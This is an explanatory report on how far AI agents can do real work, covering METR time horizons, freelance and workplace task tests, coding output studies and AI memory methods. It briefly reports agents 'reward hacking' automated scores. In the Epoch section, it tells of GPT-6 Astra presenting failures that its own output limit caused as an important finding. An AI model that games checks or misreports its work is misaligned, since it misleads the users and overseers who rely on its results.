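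*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update published by METR on 20 November 2026, added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

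Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If that continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2028. But it isn't clear what such a long horizon would mean. METR notes that most projects that take people months involve working with others, whereas its tasks at the time required no interaction with people. An agent with a three-year horizon might replace an employee completely, or it might need a manager's comments every week, and the measure did not distinguish between the two.

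For the update, METR also tested models' judgement in AI research. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. In another test, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

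These weaknesses matter more for growth than their narrow subject suggests. If agents can complete a week-long programming project but can't tell which projects are worth doing, people still have to choose them, and the pace of research depends partly on how fast they choose.

### What the measure can bear

Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 earlier tasks, using a more flexible curve. Overall, the time a person needs is a good guide to how hard a software task is for AI, but it barely predicts difficulty for tasks that take between two and 30 minutes. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller improvement than progressing from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Some of the rise after GPT-4 was within this range, where gains are easier.

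Similar stretches may exist among tasks longer than 30 hours, which the earlier set did not include. If so, horizons could jump with little real improvement in the models, or stall while the models kept improving. This makes forecasts of year-long horizons much less reliable than the smooth trend suggests.

The human times are rough as well. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take eight hours or more. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. These errors affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with various allowances for uncertain timings, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.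 But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A model's estimated horizon can also depend on a few tasks. In 2025 the critical post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the estimates for the best models then depended on 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded almost 60% of the time at tasks of one to two hours, because it solved none that took two to four hours. A year later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to about seven when METR left out the tasks it had made public, mainly because the model did unusually well on a few of them.

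Some people at METR think that the time horizon understates what agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Agents have also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), projects that would have taken a person weeks or months. Both products had flaws, but a 12-hour horizon might suggest that a model couldn't come close to finishing either. Such projects have very exact specifications and let an agent test its work as it goes, which are the conditions in which checking and repairing errors helps it most.

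Most jobs are messier than the tasks METR uses to test AI models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model in METR's original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks. Models may still do worse on messy work than on tidy tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolating from METR's results gives an 80% horizon (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's work.

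Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the right scale for robotics. A heating engineer frees a corroded nut in about a minute and may spend an hour on the paperwork, but freeing the nut is harder for a machine.

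### Why training favours tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a model's many attempts. For a programming task, developers can get the score by running the program on a set of tests. If that takes one second, a single computer can score 86,400 attempts a day. If the task is to choose a direction for a research team, it may take a year to see how the choice turned out, and even then the result may depend more on luck than on judgement. Developers could ask experts to score the choice straight away, but experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree.

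This difference helps explain why AI models became excellent at mathematics and programming before they could design a useful evaluation. METR points out that developers can train models on any kind of task that a program can grade. METR's main task set consists of such tasks, so its results tend to overstate how well models do at other work.

Training on automatic scores also teaches a model to pass the test rather than do what the person wanted. An agent might pass every test with code that no colleague could understand or extend. METR reviews suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

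Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that critics confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI not improving at them. In his view, AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. His best example is a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, compiled by the nonprofit Redwood Research. Experts and models both score each argument, and Redwood compares the scores. If progress continued as it has since 2023, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd also cites a demanding legal test on which GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 could complete about 16% by November.

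This is good evidence that progress isn't confined to mathematics and code, as are METR's improved ratings for evaluation design. It is weaker evidence that skill carries over from checkable tasks to the rest, because once experts have scored a thousand arguments, developers can train models on such scores, which makes philosophy partly checkable too. In another of Todd's examples, a test of "research taste", models design experiments that get good results with little computing power, and a computer can measure how well they do. Todd thinks both that skill generalises and that the usual training methods also work on tasks that are hard to check, only more slowly.

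The economic effects depend heavily on how much each contributes. If skill carries over, AI systems that get better at programming will also get better at planning and negotiating, with little extra effort by developers. If it mostly doesn't, every field will need its own supply of scored examples, much as robots need data on each new kind of physical work, and progress will come last in fields where results arrive late. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

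Much of a heating engineer's work lies in between. The pressure gauge shows by the next morning whether her repair has held, so a company that repaired a thousand boilers a day would soon have plenty of results to train an AI on. But it may take ten years to find out whether she was right to talk a customer out of buying a new boiler.

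## How much real work AI agents complete

METR's tasks come with full instructions and an automatic score, but most paid work ends with a client or manager deciding whether to accept it. AI agents do worse by that standard, though they are improving quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects in October 2025, and the best model completed 41.3% in November 2026. That month, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own tasks, and none could do any of them to the standard it expects of its staff. In software, where agents already write much of the code, only a small part of the extra output has reached users.

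### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index* that people had already done, mostly for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the work, and the freelancer's finished product. The projects include animation, architecture and data analysis. The median time people took was 11.5 hours, and the median cost was $200.

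An agent receives the brief and files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers had tried scoring projects with detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

Six agents took part in 2025, and the best, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average. About 46% of the agents' products were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, and 18% included corrupted files. An incomplete product might be an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Agents often failed because they couldn't check work that has to be seen or heard, such as a house that must look the same from every side.

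*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each completed about 21%. A pass-or-fail score can rise this steeply because it doesn't count partial progress. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues also had judges compare agents' work directly, and found that newer models were already getting closer to acceptable work, though nearly all of their work still failed.

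Even so, agents do much worse on freelance projects than on software tests. METR estimates GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. On METR's curve, a model with that horizon would complete about two thirds of tasks that take a person 11.5 hours, but GPT-6 Astra completed only a fifth of the freelance projects.

The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that agents could do all remote work. It also leaves out back-end programming, which is writing the code behind the parts of a website that users see, because judges couldn't easily inspect it in a browser. Agents are unusually good at programming, so leaving it out probably lowers their score.

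The judges also had an easier job than a real client because they could compare the AI's work with a finished human version. They took 11 minutes per project on average. A client with nothing to compare against might not know that a floor plan is wrong until the builder finds the error.

### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, tests models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round of tests. People graded each result against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

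Even so, a person could have more than a third of the work left to do. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who knew about the limit could easily correct the report, but finding the error might take almost as much understanding as running the experiment.

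*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November round and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so those scores would not have predicted the difference. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious handicap for an agent that has to catch its own mistakes.

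No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses tasks. In October it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing all the tasks that remain. The study is also small, covering five kinds of task from one organisation. Employees' first drafts often need revision too.

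### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has a record of tasks that its researchers gave to agents because they wanted the work done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents succeeded at these tasks without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) breaks down the results by how long a person would have needed for each task.

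| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Nobody timed a person on these tasks or graded each result by hand. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and excluded tasks whose outcomes were uncertain. The company updated its method for the November comparison. If agents fail more often when the outcome is unclear, the true success rates are lower.

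Agents' success also varies by type of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Counting only unaided success understates how much work agents save. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who spends five minutes redirecting an agent on a six-hour task still saves nearly all of the six hours, but the task doesn't count as an unaided success.

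OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep access to the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, agents raise output per person by about two thirds. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest agents can be very useful even when they fail half the time.

In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the company's public prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays much less to run its own models. Other employers would pay closer to the public price, and few could justify that expense for an ordinary office job.

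### Why benchmarks give longer horizons

Naam argues that records like OpenAI's prove that the benchmarks are misleading. His figures imply that agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. By contrast, he says the best model available on 1 September was predicted to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. That prediction was calculated from the model's score on Epoch's benchmark index, not measured by METR.

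We can roughly estimate time horizons from OpenAI's success rates by fitting METR's curve to them and treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The October rates give an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure, and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The March rates give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes and a 50% horizon of 51 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the pace on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they are far below the two-hour minimum task length in the data.

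Some critics reply that many requests are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in another team's system, or to make an unworkable method work. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, even at the shortest tasks. The table excludes impossible requests from the October record, on the assumption that they were equally common in both groups.

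| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

Impossible requests could therefore explain much, but probably not all, of the 33-fold gap Naam finds between the prediction for OpenAI's models and their record at work. Nobody has published the true share of impossible requests, but even if it were 30%, about a sevenfold gap would remain.

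People also give agents harder work as the agents improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who gave Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length allows for part of this change, but a three-hour task in October may have required more judgement than one in March, in which case the agents improved more than the record suggests. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, in which case the agents improved less. OpenAI warned that its figures can't separate better agents from changes in what people delegate. The figures also cover only delegated work, so 46% is not the share of all two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents were doing.

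Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain why the best model's predicted horizon was 133 times as long as the one OpenAI recorded, but not the 33-fold gap that remains when Naam uses the prediction for OpenAI's own models, or the 41-fold gap he finds for Google's. Anthropic's published figures don't show whether it is that far ahead. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, so the figure can't be converted into a rate of unaided success.

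Part of the gap exists because METR times newcomers to a project rather than employees who know it. Naam's conversion from index scores to horizons may also be unreliable for the strongest models, because METR has had trouble measuring horizons as long as theirs.

Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate how much work a firm can hand over without supervision. Horizons were short at two companies, so a quirk in one company's records probably doesn't explain them. But his argument is weaker as a forecast of slow progress, because agents' success at OpenAI on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

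### More code, fewer extra products

Programmers who use agents produce far more code, but an accepted code change is still several steps away from a product that someone uses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

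The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain little of the gain.

AI's share of the doubling is less certain. The main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.46 times as productive by April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusts for company-wide changes in the same months. Other methods gave smaller effects. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so heavy users may have been people whose output would have risen anyway.

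AI use raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Older programs may benefit less because earlier fixes have made each one different and its documentation no longer describes it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, through to published software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect on finished software was much smaller.

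| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The weak-link theory predicts this decline down the table. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what one stage passes on and the human effort at the next. That is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. By their formula, with an elasticity of 0.25, unlimited code would raise the number of releases by only 26% if code made up half the value of a release.

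This is some of the most direct evidence that other tasks limit the gains from AI in one kind of task. But it covers stages within one industry, which may be harder to substitute for one another than the goods and services of a whole economy. It also comes from a period when the tools changed every few months and firms had little time to reorganise.

Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a team might put twice as many improvements into each release without releasing more often. Pull requests rose 2.5-fold and releases 1.3-fold, so the average release may contain nearly twice as many changes as before. The value of those changes to users is unknown.

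### Review, integration and demand

Someone has to decide whether new code is safe to accept. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by 50%, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. A heating firm would have the same problem if its agents wrote a hundred quotes a day and one engineer had to check them all.

The company handled the work mainly by letting software check it. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, leaving written comments on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% afterwards.

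The lighter review may have done no harm, since the share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security flaw or a confusing design can go unnoticed for years. This bottleneck was temporary if automated review is good enough to catch such problems. Otherwise, the company has postponed some of the work of finding and fixing them.

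New code also has to work with the rest of the program. Ten agents can write ten features at once, but two of the features may alter the same file or make opposite assumptions about how customers pay. Someone then has to reconcile them, test the whole program and decide what to publish. More agents make this harder, because possible conflicts grow faster than the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs that could conflict, and twenty make 190. Demirer and colleagues found that gains shrink between writing code and releasing it, but their data don't show how much of the loss comes from integration rather than from review or a lack of worthwhile ideas.

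Finally, people have to want the product. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and the Google Play Store. Overall, more new apps have been released since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new apps get hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered the good ones yet. People also have limited time for apps, and wouldn't spend twice as long using them just because twice as many were available.

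Weak demand for apps doesn't imply weak demand for everything AI can produce. The marketplaces exclude software that companies write for themselves, and a program that saves an hour of work can be valuable to a company even if only twenty people use it. The marketplaces are also a poor measure of improvements to existing apps. Both studies of developers ended before the models of autumn 2026, which may be better at review and integration as well as at writing code.

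## How AI systems store, retrieve and lose information

An AI agent can finish a project and have no record of it the next day, because each new conversation starts with an empty context window. Developers work around this mainly by saving text and putting some of it back into the window later. On tests of recalling a fact stated many conversations earlier, the best systems are now right more than 90% of the time. They are less dependable when the fact has since changed, or when they have to bring it up without being asked.

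Suppose a heating firm uses an AI model to answer customers and book visits. In March, a customer reporting low boiler pressure mentions that he can't hear the doorbell and asks the engineer to phone from outside. In June, he writes that he has a new phone number. In October, he reports that the pressure has dropped again and asks for a visit on Thursday. Unless the engineer gets both earlier details, she will ring the bell or call his old number, get no answer and drive away.

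### Keeping everything in the context window

During the March conversation, the remark is in the context window. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes how relevant every earlier token is to each one. It can therefore use the remark without a separate search. The simplest way to remember the remark would be to keep every conversation in the window until October.

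Processing long text takes a lot of computation, because in the standard design ten times as much text needs a hundred times as many comparisons. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the processing required for chat histories of about 100,000 tokens. A model that received the whole history processed 95,700 tokens per question and took 8.7 seconds. When a search picked out ten relevant messages first, it processed 1,800 tokens and took 1.1 seconds.

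Google's Gemini 3 has a context window of a million tokens, which would hold all of one customer's messages to a heating firm. But Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, says that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed it "by orders of magnitude".

A model can also fail to use a fact that is in its context window. The small 2025 model that Zhou and colleagues used answered only 22% of questions correctly when given the full history, compared with 78% when given just the search results. Newer models are far better at this. In *MemStrata*, Yadav (2026) gave a 2026 model of similar size the full histories from the same test, and it answered 464 of 500 questions (93%) correctly. The two studies graded answers differently, but that can hardly explain a gap of about 70 percentage points.

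### Replacing old conversation with a summary

When a context window fills up, software can have the model summarise the older part and then discard the original. The summary has to be short, so the model must predict in March which details will matter in October. "Customer reported low pressure, engineer topped up the system" would be a good summary of the March conversation, but it omits the doorbell.

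Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes this kind of loss in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked hard to find together, because the summary omitted the reason for it.

Repeated summaries make the problem worse. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each monthly rewrite, it has only a 48% chance of surviving the seven rewrites between March and October (0.9^7). If the firm has deleted the original messages, no later search can recover a lost detail.

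### Saving notes and searching them

The firm could instead save every message, or notes about it, outside the model. To search this store, software usually turns each entry and the current request into embeddings and compares them:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the request and d is the embedding of a saved entry. The result is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction, which they tend to do when the texts are about the same thing. The software puts the entries with the highest results into the context window.

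A search may miss a useful entry because it isn't similar to the request. The October message is about boiler pressure, so the search will favour earlier messages on the same subject, and a remark about a doorbell may come far down the list. The agent could run another search for access instructions before it books the visit, but only if it allows for the possibility that they exist. The firm could also include a short customer profile in every conversation, but this would help only if a person or program had added the doorbell remark to it.

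*Remember When It Matters* (2026) tries another solution, in which a separate memory agent watches the main agent work. The paper reports that a memory helps most when it is brought up just as the main agent is about to ignore it. In one airline task, a timely reminder of the rules stopped the agent from changing a ticket that didn't allow changes.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether having a model write notes is worthwhile. They compared a plain search of the original messages with six systems that turn conversations into summaries, facts or linked notes. On LongMemEval-S, a widely used test, plain search got 78% of the questions right and the best note-taking system got 64%. Writing the notes also took between six minutes and three and a half hours per conversation. Better search mattered more than better notes, since a stronger embedding model alone raised plain search's score from 63%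 to 78%.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the search with a perfect one, which used the test's own record of where each answer was. Four of the six systems still produced much worse results than the original messages did, so they had lost information while writing the notes. The other two had kept nearly everything, but their scores with the best real search were 21 to 22 points lower than with the perfect one. All the tests used a small model, and a stronger one might write better notes. The easiest way to protect against this loss is to keep the original messages alongside any notes.

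### Why changing the weights erases old knowledge

A model could also learn the remark the way it learned everything else, by changing its weights. The trouble is that each weight contributes to many different answers. A model with only two weights is enough to show why this matters:

y = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

Both weights are 1, and the model has correctly learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. Now it has to learn that the inputs (1, 0) should give 3, but it currently gives 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight according to its part in the error:

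change in w_i = η × (target − y) × x_i

η (eta) sets the size of the step. With η = 1, the first weight rises from 1 to 3. The second stays at 1 because its input was 0. The model now gives the right answer to the new question, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

Weights of 3 and −1 would get both answers right. Training on the new example alone will never produce them, because it leaves the second weight unchanged. Researchers call this loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting.

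Language models can suffer severe forgetting when they are trained on new information. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that a model's score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after it was trained on new facts in a way that could change all its weights.

### Methods that limit forgetting

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight model, alternating between the examples leads to 3 and −1. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes access to old data during training as the most reliable protection. But someone has to keep that data and pay to train on it again, and a firm that downloads a finished model usually doesn't have the data.

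Another method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might add the product of two narrow tables with 65,536 numbers between them, 0.4% as many. In the same experiment, the score on old questions still fell by 71%, probably because the addition affects every answer, including answers to those questions. A firm could keep a separate addition for each customer and switch it off for everyone else, but a customer's new facts could still interfere with that customer's old ones.

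Sparse updates change only a few weights, chosen because the new fact uses them much more than older knowledge does. If the two-weight model had a third weight that was active only for the new question, raising it from 0 to 2 would correct the new answer without changing the old one. In the experiment, sparse updates taught the model as many new facts as the other methods, and the old score fell by only 11%. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports similarly little forgetting after adding such memory slots to existing models, though the best way of choosing slots varied by task. Models learned facts in both studies, so the results are weaker evidence about skills.

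Google researchers have designed models in which part of the network keeps learning during use. In Titans, from late 2024, a small network inside the model acts as its memory. In simplified form, the model updates it as each piece of text arrives:

M_t = (1 − α)·M_(t−1) − θ·∇ℓ

M stands for the memory's weights, α for the fraction that fades at each step, and θ (theta) for the size of the update. The gradient ∇ℓ is larger when the memory predicted the new text badly, so surprising text changes the memory more, while an ordinary remark about a doorbell might change it only slightly. Nested Learning, a 2025 successor, lets different parts of a model change at different speeds, so fast learning in one part need not overwrite slower learning in another.

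Storing the doorbell in the weights would be awkward for the heating firm even without forgetting. The firm would need to keep separate weights for each customer or risk mixing them up. It would have to retrain the model when the phone number changed in June. It also couldn't easily check where a remembered fact came from, or delete it if the customer asked.

### What the memory tests measure

LoCoMo, an early test of memory across conversations, has ten histories averaging about 21,000 tokens, according to *Back to Basics* (2026). A modern model can read any of them in full. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history. The histories average about 104,000 tokens in the small version (LongMemEval-S) and over a million in the medium one (LongMemEval-M).

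*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark with 2,000 questions about 100 conversations of up to ten million tokens. Each conversation follows one person's life or project, so a system can't rely on abrupt changes of topic to find the right passage. MemoryAgentBench also has about 2,000 questions on text that a system has already received.

AI systems have recently scored well on questions that ask directly for a stated fact. Yadav's system searches the original messages and gives the model up to 24,000 tokens of them. It got 92.6% on the small version of LongMemEval, almost the same as the model got when given the full history, which is nearly five times as much text. On the medium version it got 85.4%. Most of the extra errors were on questions about dates or about several conversations. Yadav sells the system and used these tests while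 developing it, so it may do worse on new conversations.

Scores on BEAM seem to have improved even faster. In 2025 no method that Tavakoli and colleagues tried scored above about 0.34 out of 1 on million-token conversations. Yadav reports 0.74 on 300 questions at that length. The comparison is rough because the questions and graders weren't identical, and grading can change scores a lot. On LoCoMo, the same answers from Yadav's system scored 78% when the grader saw only the official answer and 91% when it could also check the conversation.

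Direct questions are only one use of memory. The table gives results for several others.

| What the system has to do | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fact the user stated | 94% | Yadav |
| Give the latest version of a changed fact | 95% | Yadav |
| Combine facts from several conversations | 88% | Yadav |
| Notice that the user never said something | 77% | Zhou and colleagues |

The last result comes from the weaker 2025 model and only 30 questions. These were like asking the firm's agent whether the customer has a dog when he has never mentioned one. This was one of the few cases where notes beat plain search, which scored 70%. A search always returns something, and a model may mistake a loosely related message for an answer.

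The 95% for changed facts is also less reassuring than it looks, because the question is about the thing that changed. The firm's agent has a harder task, since it may find the March remark with the old number and have no reason to look for a newer one. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduced Memora, a test that checks for this error by requiring answers to avoid outdated facts.

*Momento* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem when agents had to act. It tested five fairly small models on 161 service tasks, such as bookings and orders, that depended on earlier conversations. The best model completed 78% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48% all three times. Agents often assumed that information from the earlier conversations was still current and didn't check it, for example whether a customer's membership was still valid.

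*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use what happened earlier to act better later. Its 701 tasks have an average of about seven linked parts. In one, an agent buys a television and must later choose a stand that fits it, although the later request doesn't repeat the size. Agents with almost perfect scores on LoCoMo completed few of these tasks. Some of the failures probably reflect poor planning or reasoning, since the tasks include research-level mathematics and physics.

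*Locomo-Plus* (2026) makes a related criticism of older tests, whose questions mostly ask for facts in words similar to the user's own. The customer's October message doesn't mention doors, bells or hearing, so a system could answer "How should the engineer announce herself?" correctly every time and still tell her to ring the bell when handling that message.

### What the main assistants remember

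ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all rely on stored text that they put back into the context window. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It doesn't keep every detail, and it searches the history only when that seems likely to improve the answer.

In 2024, ChatGPT saved facts mostly when the user gave a strong hint, such as "remember this". It now also builds memories from past chats in the background, a process OpenAI calls dreaming. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections such as work and hobbies. The process also revises entries as time passes. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there.

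OpenAI's own tests show that ChatGPT's memory improved from 2025 to 2026 but still has weaknesses. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, scores rose from 68% to 83% for recalling facts, from 55% to 71% for following preferences, and from 52% to 75% on questions where the passage of time matters. These are lower than the best LongMemEval scores, perhaps because OpenAI's questions don't ask for the fact directly. One example asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", which requires ChatGPT to recall which camera the user owns.

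Claude saves entries by topic during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans it can also search past chats. By default it doesn't save sensitive matters such as health. Some organisations limit how long chats are stored, and that limit also applies to memory. With a six-month limit, an entry last updated in March would be gone by October.

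Gemini can draw on past chats and, if the user allows it, on Gmail, Google Photos and other Google services. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google began extending past-chat memory to free users outside Europe in February 2026. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may mistake a relative's tastes for the user's, suggest an anniversary dinner after a divorce, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said he doesn't usually eat steak.

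Users can read and correct much of what these assistants store, which they couldn't do with a model's weights. But deleting a conversation in ChatGPT or Claude doesn't necessarily delete the memories that came from it.

### Whether notes can replace learning

If context windows keep growing and search keeps improving, AI systems probably won't need continual learning to remember facts about a person. The doorbell and the phone number fit in two sentences, and a dated note is easier to check, correct and delete than a change to the weights. Most of the remaining failures happen because a system doesn't look for the note or doesn't notice that it is out of date, and changing the weights wouldn't obviously fix either problem.

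Skills are a harder case. Patel, a podcast host, spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his own production work and found that they didn't improve with practice as his human editors did. He compares giving a model written feedback to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after one mistake and handing the next one a page of instructions, which would never be enough.

But his own experience is partly an argument for longer memory. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it his rewrites, its next suggestions got better, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Much of it might have lasted if the software had saved the rewrites and put them into the next session. A context window can hold examples as well as facts, and a model can learn things from them that a summary leaves out.

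The amount of experience is still a problem. Someone who hears or reads 9,000 words an hour, about the speed of speech, takes in around 16 million words in a working year of 1,800 hours. That is over 20 million tokens, or about 20 times a million-token window. Most of it isn't worth keeping, but a system that saves only notes has to decide early which parts are. An editor may gradually develop a feel for what an audience likes without ever having a thought that would make a useful note.

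Some skills, such as feeling when a corroded nut is about to give, can't be written down in a note. A robot that had learned such a skill could still pass on its sensor recordings, and its maker could retrain the model on them and older data every few months, giving every robot the skill. Patel sees this pooling of experience as a great advantage AI would have over people.

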